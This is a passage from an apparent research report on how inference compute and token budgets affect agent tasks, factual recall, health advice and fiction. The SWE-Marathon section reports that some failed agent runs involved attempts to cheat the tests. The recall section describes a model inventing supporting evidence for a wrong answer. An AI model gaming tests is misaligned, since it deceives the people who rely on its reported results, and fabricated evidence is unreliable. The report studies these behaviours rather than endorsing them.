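A cap lowers performance much more on hard contest problems and on repairs in large, unfamiliar projects. For repairs, the effect depends heavily on which tokens the cap counts. On DeepSWE tasks that models solved at every effort setting, Sun and colleagues found that input tokens made up 69% to 91% of the cost and reasoning tokens at most 15%. A cap on reasoning alone would still let the agent read files and run tests, while a tight cap on all tokens could stop it before it found the bug.

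## How much inference compute do long agent tasks need?

In a long run, an agent uses some of its compute for search, which means trying a fix, seeing it fail and trying another. But a long task would need many tokens even if the agent never made a mistake, because it has many steps. To move a website to a new server, an agent has to install the software, copy the data, change the settings and check the pages. Each step uses tokens, so the minimum compute tends to be higher for longer tasks.

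### Where the tokens go

Agents write very little of the text they process, because the model rereads the whole transcript at every step. If each step adds *m* tokens to the transcript, then after *n* steps the model has processed a total of

*m* × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

With 1,000 tokens per step, 100 steps come to about 5 million tokens and 200 steps to about 20 million, so doubling the number of steps quadruples the total.

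This growth slows once a scaffold like that of McFadyen and colleagues starts replacing older turns with summaries. Doubling the number of steps then roughly doubles the total.

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 large technical projects, such as building a C compiler or a chat service like Slack. The paper estimates that an expert would need 40 to 400 hours, depending on the project. The average run processed 27.2 million tokens, but the model wrote only about 140,000 of them. Most of the rest were the same instructions and tool outputs, sent again with each request.

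Token use also depended heavily on the scaffold, the software around the model. GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.4 million tokens per run in one scaffold and 4.8 million in another. A compute floor measured in total tokens therefore depends on the scaffold as well as on the model and the task.

### Tokens against human working time

In July 2026, AISI compared the compute floors of 289 tasks with the time a skilled person would take to do them. A task's compute floor was the fewest tokens with which any tested model had succeeded. The tasks were 78 of AISI's own capture-the-flag tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do.

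The floor rose with human time roughly as a power law:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^*b*, with *b* between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens if *b* is 1, and about five times as many if *b* is 0.7. Tasks vary widely around the trend, so human time gives only a rough idea of how many tokens a particular task needs.

AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These rise much faster than the fitted law. A 40-hour week contains 2,400 minutes, so under the law a week's task would need about 230 to 2,400 times as many tokens as a minute's task, whereas the round figures increase about a million-fold.

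The lower estimate for a week looks more plausible as a minimum. AISI's simulated 20-hour cyberattack needed at least 30 million tokens, and at the fitted exponents a 40-hour task would need 50 to 60 million. Some long projects need far fewer tokens. In one SWE-Marathon task, which is to rewrite a robotics program for a different machine-learning toolkit and make it faster, successful runs used a median of only 2.2 million, although every task in the benchmark is estimated at 40 hours or more. Week-long projects can use billions of tokens, but that may be more than they need.

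Two biases affect the fitted exponent. Models succeed more often on short tasks, so there are more successful runs among which to find one that used unusually few tokens. This makes the law look steeper than it is. The analysis also has to leave out tasks that no model solved, and the longest tasks that remain may be ones that happen to need few tokens, which would make the law look flatter. It isn't clear which bias is larger.

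### A larger budget gives a longer time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the usual method, which is to run a model six times on each task and fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the time a human expert takes. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

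A token cap shortens the measured horizon because it turns the longest tasks into certain failures. AISI estimated 80% time horizons on its narrow cybersecurity tasks at two budgets:

| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent frontier model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours |
| The frontier trend | About 2 hours | About 14 hours |

At the frontier, 20 times as many tokens made the horizon seven times as long. If the compute floor were the only obstacle, the horizon should have grown at least 20-fold under the fitted law. Models must therefore fail many long tasks even when they have enough tokens for the shortest successful run. To reach 80% reliability, they need spare tokens to correct mistakes, and some mistakes can't be corrected.

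The token budget also affects how fast models seem to improve. Among models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI's earlier estimate that horizons double every 4.7 months came from tests with the smaller budget, so it may have understated the pace.

Larger token budgets don't have to make each run very expensive. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI worked on the study with Irregular, a security company that ran its own tests.

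On difficult tasks, the average cost of a success first fell and then rose as the budget grew. With a small budget, hardly any runs succeed, so the cost of the failures is spread over very few successes. With a very large budget, much of the money goes on runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake or can't solve the problem. The budget with the lowest cost per success can therefore be well below the budget needed to show everything a model can do.

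These are cybersecurity results, and AISI notes that gains at high budgets appear weaker on some software tasks in METR's data. The effect is also becoming difficult to measure on the best models. METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks don't extend far enough. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the capabilities of public models in this area are getting harder to measure.

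### MirrorCode and billion-token budgets

Epoch AI and METR built *MirrorCode*, a benchmark with very generous budgets, to find out how large a software project an agent can finish alone. The agent must rebuild one of 25 existing programs without seeing its source code. It can run the original program and read its documentation, and it can check its own version against visible tests any number of times. It solves the task if its version produces exactly the same output as the original on every test, including hidden ones.

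The original experiments allowed a billion tokens per attempt on most programs. The leaderboard now allows ten billion tokens and seven days. Many other software benchmarks stop after $1 to $10 of compute, even on tasks that would take a person weeks.

Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks. The rebuilt program failed one of 2,001 tests, so the task didn't strictly count as solved, but the program did nearly everything the original does.

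The run's $251 cost sets a rough upper limit on the number of tokens it processed. At the standard price of $5 per million input tokens, $251 buys about 50 million. Tokens reread from a cache cost roughly a tenth as much, so the run may have processed up to about 500 million.

The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that when the benchmark came out in June 2026, Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%. All the models could reliably rebuild the small programs, but none could rebuild any of the largest. Even failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests. A single run on one of the largest programs lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

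MirrorCode is good evidence that a model can make use of hundreds of millions of tokens under favourable conditions. It is weaker evidence about long projects in general, because the original program is an exact specification and the agent can test its work at any time. Many of the programs also divide into separate commands, which an agent can build one after another. The models may also have seen the original code in training, but they rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorisation when checked and failed to rebuild some that did, so memorisation alone probably doesn't explain the scores.

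### Does progress come from spending more?

If newer models complete longer tasks only because they use more tokens, progress could slow once runs become too expensive. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, argues that this is a serious possibility, but the AI safety group Redwood Research disputes his reading of the data.

*Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (Ord, October 2025) first used short questions to compare the reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the older model that Ord assumed it was built on. Ord plotted Sonnet 3.7's scores at different token counts and estimated how well it would do with only as many tokens as the older model used. Any remaining gain over the older model had to come from better use of the same compute.

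| Benchmark | Gain at equal tokens | Further gain from more tokens | Share from more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME (competition problems) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

These figures cover one pair of models, both now old. The split also credits inference compute with a gain that depends on training. Reinforcement learning taught Sonnet 3.7 to reason usefully at up to 30 times the length, and the older model might have gained little from the same number of tokens.

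In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord used a METR chart that shows how each model's time horizon grows with spending. He divided the cost of reaching a given horizon by its length in human hours. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and, for two-hour tasks, $120 an hour, which was also his figure for a human software engineer. The earlier o3 cost $350 an hour at its longest horizon. Ord concluded that hourly costs were probably rising with task length, though he warned that the chart's prices for OpenAI's models might be several times too high.

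Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects that longer tasks also cost more when people do them. Suppose one model completes a one-hour task for $5 and its successor completes a ten-hour task for $50. Spending per task has risen tenfold, but if a person costs $120 an hour, both models cost about 4% as much as human labour. If the successor needed $600 instead, it would cost 50% as much as human labour, leaving little room for another such increase before it cost more than a person. Redwood Research counts only this second case as inference scaling.

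At Ord's rate of $120 an hour and 40 hours a week, the human cost for gotree would be between $9,600 and $81,600. Opus 4.7's $251 is between 0.3% and 2.6% of that. Failed runs would raise the model's cost. If only one run in four produced a program this good, the average cost per successful program would be about $1,000, still at most about 10% of the human cost.

Redwood Research illustrated its argument with invented curves. It suspected, but had not measured, that most progress in 2025 came with AI costs staying at a constant share of what humans would cost for the same work. It thought the gold-medal results at the mathematical olympiad were a likely exception, because they probably depended on using much more compute relative to human effort.

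A later analysis of METR's data tested the idea directly by comparing the token cost of each model's successful runs, on tasks close to its 50% time horizon, with the human cost. Frontier models cost roughly 3% as much as people, and this share had not risen as horizons grew. Even when the analysis counted only successes that cost less than 1/32 of the human cost, time horizons doubled about every three months.

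The analysis also explains why Ord's figures were so much higher. Ord's method divides the budget needed to reach a 50% horizon by the length of that horizon. But the horizon depends partly on the model's successes at much longer tasks, so the budget has to be large enough for those tasks. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, while reaching a horizon in that range took a budget of over $10.

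There was still no upward trend when failed runs were included. Counting only successes could have understated agents' costs, since a model may succeed mainly on the tasks that need the fewest tokens. On METR's tasks, Redwood Research's account fits the data better than Ord's. The dispute matters less for a compute cap, because a cap limits tokens regardless of what a person would have cost.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out another weakness in Ord's concern about lasting costs: he looked only at models that were the best available when they came out, so his analysis misses how much cheaper the same performance becomes afterwards. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games.

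### Errors accumulate

More steps give an agent more chances to fail. If it has a 99% chance of getting each step right and can't repair its mistakes, it completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. If it notices and repairs half of its mistakes, its success rate rises to 61%. Checking each step uses tokens, but it can raise the success rate far more on a long task than on a short one.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of this decline. An agent has the same risk of failure for each minute that a person would need, so its success rate halves each time the task grows by one 50% time horizon. He later changed his mind. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that fits METR's data better. It adds a parameter *k* for how the risk changes with task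 length. For an agent with a 50% horizon of *T*, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

2^(−(*t*/*T*)^*k*)

In Ord's original model, *k* is 1. Hamilton estimates that it is about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The table shows the success rates these values imply if the 50% horizon is the same in every column.

| Task length | Constant risk (*k* = 1) | AI agents (*k* = 0.6) | People (*k* = 0.37) |
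|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |

Agents therefore do better on very long tasks than the constant-risk model predicts, and worse on short ones. A mixture of tasks that suit the agent and tasks that don't would produce this pattern even if agents didn't become more reliable as they worked. METR's results for GPT-5 look like such a mixture. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would mostly help with the tasks where its results were mixed.

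### Why some long runs go nowhere

None of the 13 combinations of model and scaffold in SWE-Marathon succeeded in more than 30% of its runs, and runs that used more tokens did not succeed more often. When Desai and colleagues ranked the runs on each task by token use, the fifth that used the fewest tokens succeeded 11.3% of the time, compared with 8.3% for the fifth that used the most. As with long attempts at mathematics problems, the extra tokens may be a result of difficulty rather than the cause of the lower success rate.

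Many of the long runs were very repetitive. One agent made the same tool call 877 times in a row. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, succeeded in 41.9% of the runs with the least repetition of this kind and 3.2% of those with the most. In another scaffold, Terminus 2, 32% of tool calls exactly repeated an earlier one. Some repetition is useful, such as running the tests again after a change, but duplicate reads and edits that changed nothing made up 6% to 18% of calls, depending on the scaffold.

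Summaries may also cause failures. If a summary leaves out why an approach failed, the agent may try it again. In Terminus 2, none of the 71 scored runs that used a summary succeeded, compared with 8.9% of runs without one. But runs that need a summary are longer and probably already going worse, so the summaries may not have caused the failures. MirrorCode and the AISI tests also used summaries, and agents in those tests succeeded after tens of millions of tokens.

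Feedback often comes too late on large projects. An agent may choose a poor way to store a program's data in the first hour and discover the problem only when dozens of files depend on it. By then, fixing it may take more work than building the original did. Most SWE-Marathon tasks provide some visible tests, but the final tests are stricter. Desai and colleagues examined 526 failures on about half of the tasks. In 42% of the failures, the agent submitted code that didn't work, and in 31% it ran out of time. Another 15% involved attempts to cheat, and most of the rest came from stopping too early. All but two of the failures showed signs that the agent had not tested its work properly.

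The agents had time limits of two to ten hours, depending on the task, and didn't know what their limit was. Some of the runs that timed out might have succeeded with more time, or with a better plan for the time available. Agents can also plan too much. Cuadron and colleagues (2025) found that some kept reasoning about a task instead of acting and looking at the result.

There is much less evidence about long tasks outside software and cybersecurity. AISI has tested the relationship between tokens and human time only in those two fields. METR found that time horizons also grow exponentially in other fields, but their lengths vary widely from field to field. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when they were scored on the quality of the whole result instead of by an automatic check. A larger budget would let an agent take more steps on such work, but it wouldn't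 provide the feedback that the work lacks.

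## Why does recall of facts gain so little from longer reasoning?

Some questions, such as who won a certain award in 2010, mainly require a model to know a fact, not to follow a long series of steps or make a clever argument. Researchers call this closed-book recall when the model must answer from its weights alone, without a search tool or documents.

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, measured how much longer reasoning helps. They gave 14 reasoning models three closed-book tests:

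- **SimpleQA** (800 questions): short factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010.
- **FACTS Parametric** (600 questions): things people commonly look up, such as the highest hockey stadium in India.
- **FRAMES** (824 questions): questions that often combine several facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Pablo Picasso died.

The researchers varied the length of the reasoning with each model's effort setting or token budget. For open models that had neither, they added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop reasoning. They told most models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". They left this instruction out for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 because, with it, both models declined more than 80% of the questions.

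### More tokens and more wrong answers

Longer reasoning barely changed accuracy for most models. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy stayed almost the same on every test. GPT-5 gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort, and nothing more at high effort. Google's two Gemini 2.5 models gained over 6 points on SimpleQA when their reasoning budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, because the smallest budget often cut off their reasoning. Doubling the budget to 2,048 tokens brought no further improvement.

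Wrong answers often became more common with longer reasoning. On SimpleQA, the share of questions that GPT-5 mini got wrong rose by more than 15 points as its average reasoning grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens. The increase was 25 points for gpt-oss-20b, 12 for o3-mini and 9 for GPT-5.

When longer reasoning led to more wrong answers, it was mainly because the models attempted more questions. On SimpleQA, 95% of gpt-oss-20b's new wrong answers were to questions it had declined to answer at low effort. But two models, Grok-3 mini and a small version of DeepSeek R1, made fewer errors when they reasoned for longer. On SimpleQA, around 90% of the errors they avoided became "I don't know" rather than a right answer.

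Longer reasoning also gave models more chances to add apparent support for a weak guess. For example, gpt-oss-20b was asked when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, a society for AI research. At low reasoning effort, it considered a few years and answered that it didn't know. At high effort, it suggested 2005 and kept returning to that year. It wrote that his CV might list the award and that it remembered seeing his name among the 2005 fellows. It finally answered 2005, but the correct year is 1993.

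Zhao and colleagues also report that gpt-oss-20b's wrong answers first appeared 46% of the way through its reasoning at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. This is weak evidence that the model guessed sooner, because its reasoning was more than eight times as long at high effort, so the first wrong guess probably came after more tokens. The repetition and the invented evidence are better signs that the model got stuck on its guess.

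Taking the most common of 15 separate answers didn't help much either. Accuracy stayed about the same for most of the five models tested this way. GPT-5 mini's rate of wrong answers did fall by 8 points, mostly because its most common answer was more often "I don't know".

### What a fixed model can't add

If a model has never come across a stranger's birthday, it can't work out the date by thinking harder. Zhao and colleagues turn this intuition into a theorem. Let *c* be the question, *A* the right answer, *p* the trained model, *T* everything the model writes while working on the question, and *R* its final answer. The model writes *T* without consulting any other source, and *R* depends only on the question and *T*. Information about the right answer can therefore reach the final answer only along this chain:

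*A* → *p* → *T* → *R*

A standard result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, states that no step in such a chain can add information about its starting point. This gives

I(*A*; *R* | *c*) ≤ I(*A*; *T* | *c*) ≤ I(*A*; *p* | *c*)

Here I(*A*; *R* | *c*) is the number of bits of information that the final answer provides about the right answer, to someone who already knows the question. One bit halves a list of equally likely candidates. The final answer can't contain more information about the right answer than the weights do, however many tokens or attempts the model uses.

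Another standard result, Fano's inequality, converts the missing information into a minimum error rate. If the right answer is equally likely to be any of *m* candidates and the weights contain *I* bits of information about it, then

error rate ≥ 1 − (*I* + 1) / log₂ *m*

Suppose a question has 10,000 equally likely candidate answers and the model's weights contain 1 bit of information about which is correct. By Fano's inequality, the error rate is at least 1 − 2/log₂ 10,000, or about 85%, so longer reasoning could not raise accuracy above about 15%.

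The model may do much worse than that. If its one bit only ruled out half of the 10,000 candidates, it would be right once in 5,000 guesses. If it instead knew the answers to about 7.5% of such questions and nothing about the rest, it would get those right and still have one bit per question on average.

The theorem assumes that the weights are fixed and the model has no outside source. The 85% figure also requires the candidates to be equally likely and the answer to be unrelated to anything else the model knows. Many real facts don't fit these conditions. Some birth years are more likely than others, and a model may be able to estimate someone's birth year from the year they finished school. Zhao and colleagues give a version of the bound for unequal candidates, which becomes weaker when a few candidates are much more likely than the rest.

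The theorem also doesn't show how close a quick answer comes to the ceiling. If the weights contain the answer but the model fails to use it in a quick reply, longer reasoning could help a lot. Mathematics is an extreme case, because the question itself determines the answer and the model only has to work it out. The theorem doesn't show whether real models fail at recall because they lack a fact or because they can't retrieve it.

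A ceiling on recall doesn't predict more wrong answers unless the model attempts more questions. If a model can answer at most 15% of the questions correctly and attempts 60%, it gets at least 45% of all the questions wrong. If it attempts 90%, it gets at least 75% wrong.

### Facts that a model stores but can't recall

The best models seem to have stored many facts that they can't recall directly. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026). They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the text that comes before the fact in the article, typically about 100 words. The model then had to complete the sentence or answer a question about it, without reasoning.

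Four questions, asked without the passage, tested recall. Two of them, such as where Oasis played their first gig, followed the order of the original text. The other two, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, reversed that order.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of all the facts without reasoning, but 11% to 12% with it. Models trained to reason recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts that they hadn't stored. This suggests that reasoning mostly retrieves facts instead of deducing them.

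Reasoning helped most with obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages, but without reasoning it recalled only 63.3% of the facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% for the most visited pages. Reasoning raised recall by about 20 points for the obscure facts and 11 for the popular ones. It also helped GPT-5 more on reversed questions, which most models answered correctly less often even though they could pick the right answer from a list.

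Larger models store more facts, but they don't necessarily get better at recalling what they have stored. Google's smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, failed to store 85% of the facts, and the largest, with 27 billion, failed to store 23%. As the models grew, more of their errors came from facts they had stored but couldn't recall.

The study probably overstates the gap between storage and recall. It counted a fact as stored if the model passed either of the two tests that included the passage, but as recalled only if the model usually got all four questions right. The passage may also contain clues that help a model guess something it never stored. Wikipedia is probably among the best-covered sources in training data, so the 95% to 98% figure is probably too high for facts from elsewhere.

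### Filler and related facts

It isn't obvious why reasoning should help a model recall a single fact. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons, based on experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The experiments used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected version of SimpleQA, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from templates.

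Reasoning helps recall partly because extra tokens give the model more computation, even if the tokens mean nothing. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This raised accuracy from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the length of the filler mattered.

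Ordinary reasoning scored about 28% and 57%, only slightly more than the filler. Its lead was clearer in pass@k, with up to 100 attempts per question. In competition mathematics, by contrast, filler gave Claude Opus 4.5 only a small part of the benefit of working through the problem.

Adding filler improved results on SimpleQA-Verified up to about 2,000 tokens, but results then got steadily worse at about 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000.

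The other reason is that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to recall, which Gekhman and colleagues call factual priming. For example, the model named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off, but got the name right with reasoning on, when it listed the kings in order. To test whether such lists help in general, the researchers extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning off. This short list restored most of the benefit of reasoning and helped much more than filler of similar length.

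The model recalls these facts from its own weights, so some are wrong. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts with a model that could search the web. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the recalled facts were correct, but only 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions explain part of this difference, because they lead to more false facts and more wrong answers. A smaller difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

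Very long reasoning can make recall worse, perhaps partly because each additional fact the model recalls is another chance for error. If each recalled fact independently had a 5% chance of being false, a list of ten would contain at least one false fact 40% of the time, and a list of forty would 87% of the time.

The researchers estimated that keeping only attempts whose recalled facts were all correct would raise accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified slightly, from 27.9% to 31.3%. But checking the facts would require a search tool, and a model with a search tool could usually look up the answer directly.

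### Early gains and a long plateau

The two groups of findings are compatible because the studies mostly made different comparisons. Calderon, Gekhman and their colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning, while Zhao and colleagues mainly compared some reasoning with more.

Zhao and colleagues also tested models without reasoning and found that a small amount of it could raise accuracy substantially. GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 20.1% with almost no reasoning to 41.4% at low effort, where it used an average of 477 reasoning tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 12.6% to 22.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 from 23.0% to 25.9%. Two small Qwen models didn't improve at all, perhaps because they had stored too few of the facts.

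Even this early gain is smaller than the gain in mathematics. In Ma and Hewitt (2026), *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, gpt-oss-20b gained 15 points from reasoning on a set of trivia questions and 55 points on a set of competition mathematics problems.

GPT-5 gained much more on FRAMES, where its accuracy rose from 14.6% to 64.9%. With minimal reasoning, it had declined to answer 75% of the questions, so part of the gain came from answering more of them. But many FRAMES questions require several steps. One asks who would have been prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With a budget of 256 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out that she would have been born in 1958, ran out of tokens and wrongly answered Harold Macmillan. With 512 tokens, it worked out that she would have turned ten in 1968 and correctly answered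 Harold Wilson.

Theory also suggests that writing out the steps should help with such questions. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that a simplified model needs more capacity to combine several facts at once than to recall a single fact. The model doesn't need this extra capacity if it can write down each intermediate fact.

*AA-Omniscience*, by the AI evaluation company Artificial Analysis, is a larger test of recall at different effort settings. It has 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The published "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right. The table converts this into a share of all questions to allow comparison with the results of Zhao and colleagues.

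| Model and effort | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal | 28.1% | 62.0% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5, low | 37.4% | 47.5% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5, medium | 38.9% | 49.0% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5, high | 40.7% | 48.7% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 29.3% | 43.0% | 27.7% |
| GPT-5.2, medium | 37.7% | 37.7% | 24.6% |
| GPT-5.2, extra-high | 43.8% | 44.8% | 11.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low | 47.1% | 44.9% | 8.0% |
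| Gemini 3 Pro, high | 55.9% | 40.1% | 4.0% |

GPT-5 gained 9 points between minimal and low effort but only 3 between low and high. Its wrong answers increased by about one point between low and high, much less than on SimpleQA. GPT-5.2 kept improving for longer, but between medium and extra-high effort it gained 6 points in right answers and 7 in wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro, however, gained nearly 9 points between low and high effort while making fewer errors, so low effort doesn't always provide most of the available gain.

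Newer models gain very little at the highest effort settings. On the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 answers 77% of questions correctly at high effort, 78% at extra-high and 79% at maximum. Judging by its net scores, which subtract wrong answers from right ones, it gets about 12% or 13% wrong at each setting. On the September 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, GPT-6 Astra's net score was 44 at high effort and 43 at extra-high.

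Training affects how often a model guesses at least as much as effort does. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that, at maximum effort, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a hallucination rate of 92%, compared with 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

A cap of one or two thousand tokens per question would therefore leave most closed-book recall intact, presumably including knowledge of hazardous subjects.

### With and without search

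A search tool can supply information that the weights lack. The ceiling in the theorem can then be higher, because what the model writes depends on the search tool as well as the model. Extra compute can bring the model closer to that ceiling by letting it find and use more of the evidence.

Zhao and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 mini on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, each of which gives several obscure clues. One asks for the title of a 1980s animated film. The clues are that a 2023 article analyses the film's allegorical theme, and that someone with the same name as the article's author once won an architecture medal.

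With search, accuracy rose from 41.2% to 53.0% as the model used more compute, and wrong answers fell from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, a nearly 20-fold increase in reasoning tokens did not change accuracy, and wrong answers rose by more than 10 percentage points.

The comparison covers only one model and one kind of question, but the contrast is what we would expect from the theorem. A model with search can look up the medal winners, compare their names with authors' names and drop the candidates that don't fit. This is more like a short agent task than recalling a fact. Extra compute would probably help less with a question that a single search could answer.

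### Training for better recall

Developers have trained reasoning models heavily on mathematics and code, and this training may not teach them to recall facts by reasoning. Ma and Hewitt found that adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt improved four reasoning models' recall of facts by an average of 0.8 points. The same words made three of the four slightly worse at mathematics.

They then trained gpt-oss-20b with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to trivia questions. Its accuracy on a separate set of trivia questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%, although its average reasoning grew only from 94 to 107 tokens. Often the trained model reached the right answer sooner. It also gained 4.2 points on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, but only 0.6 points on SimpleQA, a gain that could be due to chance.

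In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) got similar improvements without written reasoning. They rewarded three small open models for answering correctly immediately, and excluded from the tests any fact that appeared in the training questions. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 30% to 46%. Voting among 32 answers from the original models helped only marginally, and prompting them to reason first helped inconsistently.

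After training, the models often did as well in one or two attempts as they previously had in 16 or 32. The original models could usually produce the same facts when given 256 attempts. The training therefore seems to have made stored facts easier to recall rather than adding new ones, and the original models must have been well below the theorem's ceiling.

None of the three models improved meaningfully on SimpleQA, where they started at 4% to 5%. They may never have stored most of those facts, or they may have given too few correct answers for the training to reinforce.

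## Does more compute improve advice, writing and judgement?

A model usually can't test medical advice, a short story or a forecast before giving it to the user. If extra compute mainly helps models that can check their own work, it should help less with these tasks. That holds so far for health advice and fiction, where extra compute has made little measurable difference. But it has improved some forecasts and made a very large difference in a test of scientific judgement.

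### Health advice

In the AISI study, McFadyen and colleagues found that all six models' HealthBench scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and the much larger full budget added only 0.3 points. But letting a model resubmit its reply added 14.2 points, and the best of ten attempts scored 0.784, against 0.501 for a single attempt.

The scaling curve shows the average score, the share of the physicians' points that a reply earned, while the other figures count only whether a reply scored above the median of 0.38. A revision that lifts a reply from 0.36 to 0.40 turns a failure into a success but hardly moves the average. Resubmitting also takes few tokens. Three submissions brought 90% of the gain, and ten attempts overtook a single attempt at a total of about 23,000 tokens, or 2,300 each. Much of the gain from resubmitting probably came before the curve levelled off.

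Reaching 0.784 also requires someone to pick the best of the ten replies, and a patient can't check them against a hidden list of criteria. In a small pilot by McFadyen and colleagues, a model that chose among attempts recovered much of the possible gain on some benchmarks. Merging attempts works less well in medicine, where it recovered only about a fifth of the possible gain in the aggregation study.

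Grading errors probably inflate the figure too. The grader was GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model. Its scores typically differed from those of two stronger models by about 0.24, and were too high about as often as too low. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out. That is true of an average, but taking the best of ten tends to select replies that the grader overrated. Suppose every reply deserves 0.20 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.24. A single reply would wrongly pass the 0.38 mark 23% of the time, and at least one of ten would do so 92% of the time. The real inflation is smaller, because the errors cluster on the same conversations.

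McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the curve may be flat because the models lack the medical knowledge, the grader can't detect further improvement, or the set-up doesn't suit the task.

Newer models scored hardly any better than older ones on HealthBench, although they usually have more knowledge and did better on the five other benchmarks in the same comparison. This suggests a problem with the grader or the criteria. Limited knowledge is also a plausible explanation, since the models had no search tool and recall gains little from longer reasoning, but it fits the comparison less well. The scores weren't near the maximum, and no reply earned full marks, but a grader can miss improvements well below that level.

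The curve stays flat at very large budgets because, in this set-up, the models soon began to repeat themselves instead of using the tokens for new work. That doesn't explain why the replies were mediocre, and the data don't show whether the cause was missing knowledge or poor grading.

### Writing

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) uses human readers to test how reasoning effort affects fiction. Seven students of English and psychology compared pairs of short stories written from the same premise, without knowing which model wrote which. Of the 60 pairs, 40 compared GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o. GPT-5 received 60.0% of the votes when it chose its own reasoning length, about 7,800 tokens on average, and 62.9% at high effort, with about 11,600.

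That 2.9-point difference is almost no evidence, because with 20 pairs per setting the study could reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more. The larger budget was also only one and a half times the smaller.

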